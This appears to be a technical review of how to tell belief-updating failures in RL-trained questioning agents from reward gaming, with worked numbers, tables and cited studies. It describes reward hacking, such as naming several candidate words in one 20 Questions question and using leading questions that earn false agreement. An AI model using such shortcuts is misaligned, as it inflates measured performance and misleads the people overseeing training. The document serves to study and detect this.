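The simplest test compares the agent's confidence with how often it is right. Suppose the agent knows that the user wants the quarterly report, but the agent has to decide whether the right person is Lee or Ortiz. Early in training it is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Later it is 95% confident and right 65% of the time. Entropy has fallen from 0.97 to 0.29 bits and accuracy has risen, so both usual curves look good. But the average log-probability of the right person has dropped from −0.97 to −1.56 bits.

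A widening gap between confidence and accuracy indicates belief collapse but doesn't prove gaming, because Jin and colleagues found that ordinary training on correct answers can also make a model overconfident. A control run without the information reward would show how much of the gap that reward added.

Some agents write a list of possibilities instead of giving probabilities. Sin and colleagues, who trained agents on visual puzzles, have a log score for such lists:

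S = −b(B) ln |B| − m (1 − b(B))

Here B is the list, |B| is its length, b(B) is the correct probability that the truth is on it, and m is a large penalty for leaving the truth out. Suppose m = 50 and the agent in the four-cup puzzle has found nothing under cups 1 and 3. A list of cups 2 and 4 scores −0.69, a list of all four scores −1.39, and a list of cup 4 alone scores −25. An unjustifiably narrow list therefore scores far worse than an overcautious one.

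To find out whether the questions or the scorer changed, a researcher can have the starting model and the trained model each score conversations from before and after training. These invented results, in bits per question, would indicate a change in the scorer:

| | Starting model scores | Trained model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from before training | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Conversations from after training | 0.8 | 1.6 |

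The trained model scores the old conversations nearly twice as high, even though their text is unchanged. If the questions had improved, the bottom row would be higher in both columns. The trained model may also have learned to interpret replies better, so the researcher should check whether the extra gain comes from assigning more probability to the true meaning.

A third model that took no part in training is a more independent scorer. *GuessingGame* (2025) offers two measures of this kind for guessing games with open-ended questions. In one, a separate language model judges which concepts each answer supports. The other uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, to remove candidates that the answer rules out. The questioning model computes neither, so its overconfidence can't raise the scores. But both measures treat the answer as true, so a false yes would still count as information.

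### Changing the reply

A researcher can also pause a conversation after the user answers a yes-or-no question, change the "yes" to "no", and measure the agent's belief again. With four equally likely meanings and a truthful user, the agent's belief in A should rise to 100% after a yes to "Do you mean A?" and fall to zero after a no. If it stays at 97% after both answers, the agent had settled on A before the user replied. If the belief reverses completely, the reply changed it, which is evidence against belief collapse. The test doesn't rule out the leading-question shortcut, though, because an agent that believes every yes also passes.

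The closest published experiment removed the replies instead of reversing them. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* tested an agent on MediQ, where it questions a simulated patient and then picks an answer to a medical question. The researchers replaced every reply with "Unknown":

| | Real replies | Every reply "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
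| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

Training raised the score by about 20 points with real replies and by 25 points without any. The agent had mostly become better at answering from the opening description, and the replies mattered about half as much as before. It also stuck to its first judgement more often, with its consistency score rising from 78.7 to 92.8.

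According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, a 30-billion-parameter model answers roughly 60–70% of MediQ cases correctly from the incomplete opening information alone. Someone who saw only the rise from 41 to 61 might wrongly conclude that the agent had learned to question patients.

### Changing the wording and the user

InfoPO's diagnostics didn't cover leading questions. A researcher can test for their effects by comparing neutral and leading wordings of the same question twice, once with the simulated user replying freely and once with the reply fixed by hand. If the leading wording produces more false yeses when the user replies freely, the user is responding to the wording. If it makes the agent more confident after an identical reply, the agent is responding to its own wording.

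The test needs enough trials to detect small differences between wordings, because GRPO can reinforce a slightly more successful wording thousands of times. A handful of trials per wording can distinguish a false-yes rate of 10% from one of 80%, but distinguishing 10% from 15% takes about 700 per wording, by the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

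Replacing the agreeable user with a contrary one, who rejects every suggestion that its instructions don't support, gives a clearer signal. Consider an agent that asks "You mean A, right?" and believes every yes. With the agreeable user, it earns an average reward of 1.76 bits and chooses the right meaning 30% of the time. With the contrary user, it earns only 0.81 bits but is right 50% of the time. Its reward falls while its real performance improves, which is hard to explain unless the old reward was partly for false agreement. An agent that asks "Which report?" earns 1 bit and is right 50% of the time with either user.

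A user who also rejects half of the correct suggestions tests for the opposite error, which is trusting refusals too much. After this user says no to A, the agent should still give A a probability of 14% rather than dropping it to zero.

Swapping one cooperative model for another is a much weaker test. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, the trained 20 Questions agent won 35.7% of its games with the answerer used in training and 31.2% with a much larger Qwen3 model. Before reinforcement learning, the agent won 13.3% and 17.5%, so the trained agent's lead shrank from about 22 percentage points to 14. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the answerer, the lead was 21 points. The agent clearly learned something that transfers, but some of its advantage may depend on which model answers.

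### Tracking belief in 20 Questions

*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* (ICML workshop, 2025) proposes tracking, from turn to turn, the probability a model assigns to the true answer. In 20 Questions, Qwen3 models updated their beliefs poorly even when the researchers controlled for question quality. Fine-tuning taught smaller student models to make coherent updates they couldn't make before. The paper also found that measuring beliefs can reveal reward hacking in models trained by reinforcement learning.

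The abstract doesn't identify the hack. The later ΔBelief-RL paper, by several of the same researchers, describes a possible example, in which agents win by listing candidate words in a question. Tracking the agent's beliefs could expose this, because an agent that has worked out the word should be confident of it before the winning question, while an agent that wins by listing might give the word a probability of only 3%. If it listed ten words at 3% each, it would win 30% of the time.

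Even without gaming, an agent's success rate can rise while its belief does not. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the belief reward gave it a much higher success rate than outcome-only training did, but its average belief in the secret word was almost the same as the untrained agent's. A policy that exploited the reward would instead raise its measured belief without winning more often.

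### Errors that no reward taught

Models make many belief errors before anyone gives them an information reward. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) compares models' beliefs with exact ones, turn by turn, in puzzles with a limited set of possible answers. When the researchers added irrelevant information to 135 rule-finding problems, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus all made substantial errors. More capable models may make fewer errors to begin with, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes'* (2025) found that larger pre-trained models' probabilities were more consistent with Bayes' theorem.

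Some errors look like laziness or cheating in a transcript. In *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025), models kept a written summary of what they knew and acted on that instead of the full conversation. When a simulated customer replied "I'm not sure", some agents left the summary unchanged and asked the same question again. Others invented memories of earlier turns, or wrongly assumed that a secret code couldn't repeat a digit and carried the mistake into later turns.

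A game printed in the ΔBelief-RL paper shows that poor updating and a shortcut can occur together. The secret word was "honeycrisp", and the answerer had confirmed that the fruit was an apple, a pear or an orange. Five of the agent's next eight questions were about fruits already ruled out, such as bananas, grapes and pineapples. Those questions earned it nothing, so they look like a failure to use the answer. The agent then won by naming three kinds of apple at once, which exploited the rules.

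The simulated user can be at fault too. In a game where the hidden city was Ujjain, in India, the user told an agent that the city wasn't in India, then placed it in central India in the next reply. In a customer-service conversation, a car changed from a Honda to a Toyota Corolla, back to a Honda and then to a Toyota Camry. No method of updating beliefs could reconcile those replies, so a researcher should check the user for contradictions before blaming the agent.

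### Belief traps

Poor updating can grow until an agent stops making progress. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, measure the distance from the truth as

Ψ(b) = −ln b(s*)

where b(s*) is the probability the agent gives to the true state. They assume that update errors grow at least in proportion to Ψ once Ψ is large, so an agent that is already far from the truth handles new evidence especially badly. Under this and some milder assumptions, they prove that beyond a threshold Ψ is no longer expected to fall. They call this the belief-trap region.

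A long, unproductive ending can make it harder for an agent to learn to ask good questions. Suppose an agent asks which report the user means, and the answer raises the probability it gives the true meaning from 25% to 50%. It then repeats itself for ten turns and fails. Some reinforcement-learning methods keep a running forecast of the final reward and credit an action by subtracting the forecast before it from what follows. If that forecast equals the probability of the true meaning and there is no discounting, the good question gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If the trainer cuts the attempt when progress stops, the same question gets 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25. In the actual training runs, the credit for early words in failed attempts drifted downward, and cutting the attempts reduced the drift.

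Zou and colleagues' method, T³, stops a training attempt when the set of remaining hypotheses has barely shrunk for several turns in a row. Because a language model's beliefs can't be observed directly, the method relies on signs such as redundant questions. Waiting longer makes it less likely to cut off an agent that has only had a few unlucky turns. By their formula, if a useful turn exceeds the threshold by 0.5 nats after allowing for bias, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, six stalled turns are enough to keep the risk of a wrong cut below 5%, though that is a long wait in a 20-turn game.

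Across five tasks, including guessing numbers and estimating a user's preferences, T³ made training more stable, improved performance by up to 30 points and cut token use by up to 34%. The agents had no information reward to exploit, so the traps came from weak reasoning.

T³ wouldn't reliably catch gaming. An agent that measures its own reward could keep ruling out hypotheses without evidence, and a false yes would look like great progress. To catch this, the researcher would have to calculate, outside the policy, which hypotheses remain, allowing for a realistic rate of false agreement.

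### Self-locking

Weak updating and weak questioning can also sustain each other. An agent that ignores good answers has little reason to ask good questions. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* adds that an agent that receives few informative answers has little chance to learn how to use them.

In the paper's preference-estimation task, the agent asks a user to compare two items on a few attributes. If one item is better on all of them, the user's choice is predictable, so the question is uninformative. A question counts as informative only if each item is better on at least one attribute.

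To test the loop, the researchers kept each sequence of questions fixed and passed the replies either to the agent or to a stronger updater, such as a hand-written rule or a more capable model. The same questions were more closely linked to reward under the stronger updater, which means that the way the agent used the answers had hidden part of the questions' value.

The remedy, AReW, shifts credit within an attempt towards turns with a good sign, such as a reply that reveals something new, and away from turns with a bad one. It leaves the outcome reward unchanged, and it improved final performance by up to 60 points across nine tasks. If an agent improves when credit favours informative turns, it was probably stuck. However, a false yes could also look like a new fact, so the signs need to be chosen carefully.

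### Telling them apart

These results are predictions based on how each failure works. None of these studies ran the full set of checks on one agent.

| Check | Poor updating | Self-locking | Exploiting a self-measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information reward during training | No steady rise | Flat or falling, while task reward rises | Rises faster than task success |
| Gain according to an accurate outside scorer | Often higher than the agent's own figure | Low, because the questions reveal little | Lower than the agent's own figure |
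| Changing yes to no | Belief moves by the wrong amount | Belief barely moves | Belief barely moves after a collapse, but reverses if the agent trusts every yes |
| Training without the information reward | Errors remain | Locking still occurs | The distortion shrinks |

The last row is the most useful, because a belief error is evidence of gaming only if the reward made it more common. It also takes the most compute, since it needs a second training run and preferably several random seeds. Even then, the result can be unclear. CIGAsk's self-scored model did much worse than the one with a frozen scorer, but its reward didn't show the sharp rise expected from successful exploitation.

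Logs can help a researcher decide which copies of a policy to test first. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports an exploratory study of a very small model playing Wordle. Coverage, roughly how well old logs represent the new policy's choices, collapsed for every policy confirmed to be hacking. A second signal helped separate harmless changes from harmful ones. The study used one random seed and only 156 possible actions, so its results may not carry over to conversations with users.

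Another test checks whether the model is deliberately seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trains a model on invented documents that state what a grader rewards, then checks whether the model's behaviour follows. For a questioning agent, some documents could state that leading questions earn reward and others that they don't. If the agent asked more leading questions after training on the first kind, that would be strong evidence of reward-seeking. If its behaviour didn't change, that would prove little, because GRPO can reinforce a habit that the model doesn't connect with reward.

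### How a question divides the candidates

All of these checks would be easier with a measure of question quality that didn't depend on anyone's reaction to the reply. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* provides one in its test suite, MT-InfoSeek, which has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge.

In its version of 20 Questions, each question divides the remaining candidates by whether the answer is yes, no or unclear. Suppose a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle remain, all equally likely. "Does it have gills?" separates the shark from the other three, so its expected information gain is 0.81 bits, whichever animal is correct. "Can it swim?" gains nothing because all four can. An agent can't raise either figure by becoming more confident.

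This would also avoid crediting a question for information the user volunteered. In the Ujjain games, one agent asked whether the city was in Karnataka. The user said no and added that the city was associated with a famous festival and the Mahakaleshwar temple. The reply nearly gave away the answer, so a belief reward could be large. Scoring the question by how it divides the remaining cities would credit it only for separating those in Karnataka from the rest.

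The other four kinds of problem give the agent a fixed menu of facts to ask for, and k is the number of missing facts it needs in the worst case. Several versions of each problem share opening information but have different answers, so an agent can't do well by always guessing the most likely answer. The suite also records final sufficiency, which is whether the facts the agent collected determine a single answer. An agent that is 97% sure of A after learning only that the user wants the quarterly report would fail this check, even if A was right.

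Models did worse as more facts were missing. They noticed that they lacked information but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, their guesses of the number missing were too low about four times as often as too high. Telling them the true number helped only slightly, and they often stopped asking too soon. They answered the logic problems correctly when they had all the facts, so the difficulty was in finding out what they needed. A bad first question did little harm if the model kept looking for relevant facts. In medical problems where one finding determines what to ask next, asking in the wrong order reduced accuracy even when the model eventually learned everything it needed.

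This behavior appears without training on an information reward, so it is a useful baseline. A model that stops early may have misjudged how much it needs to know. If it stops earlier and becomes more confident as training continues, but the information it has when it stops is less sufficient, belief collapse becomes a better explanation.

The measure doesn't detect leading questions. "Do you mean A?" and "You mean A, right?" split the four meanings the same way, so both score 0.81 bits, no matter how readily the user agrees to the second. The measure also needs a list of candidates, which is easy to write for animals but hard for holiday plans.

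Adding even an accurate test to the reward can harm training. In a student project on arithmetic puzzles, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a simple probe of a small model's internal activity could identify correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe to the reward, performance collapsed. A researcher who trains on one of these measures should therefore keep another out of training to check the result.
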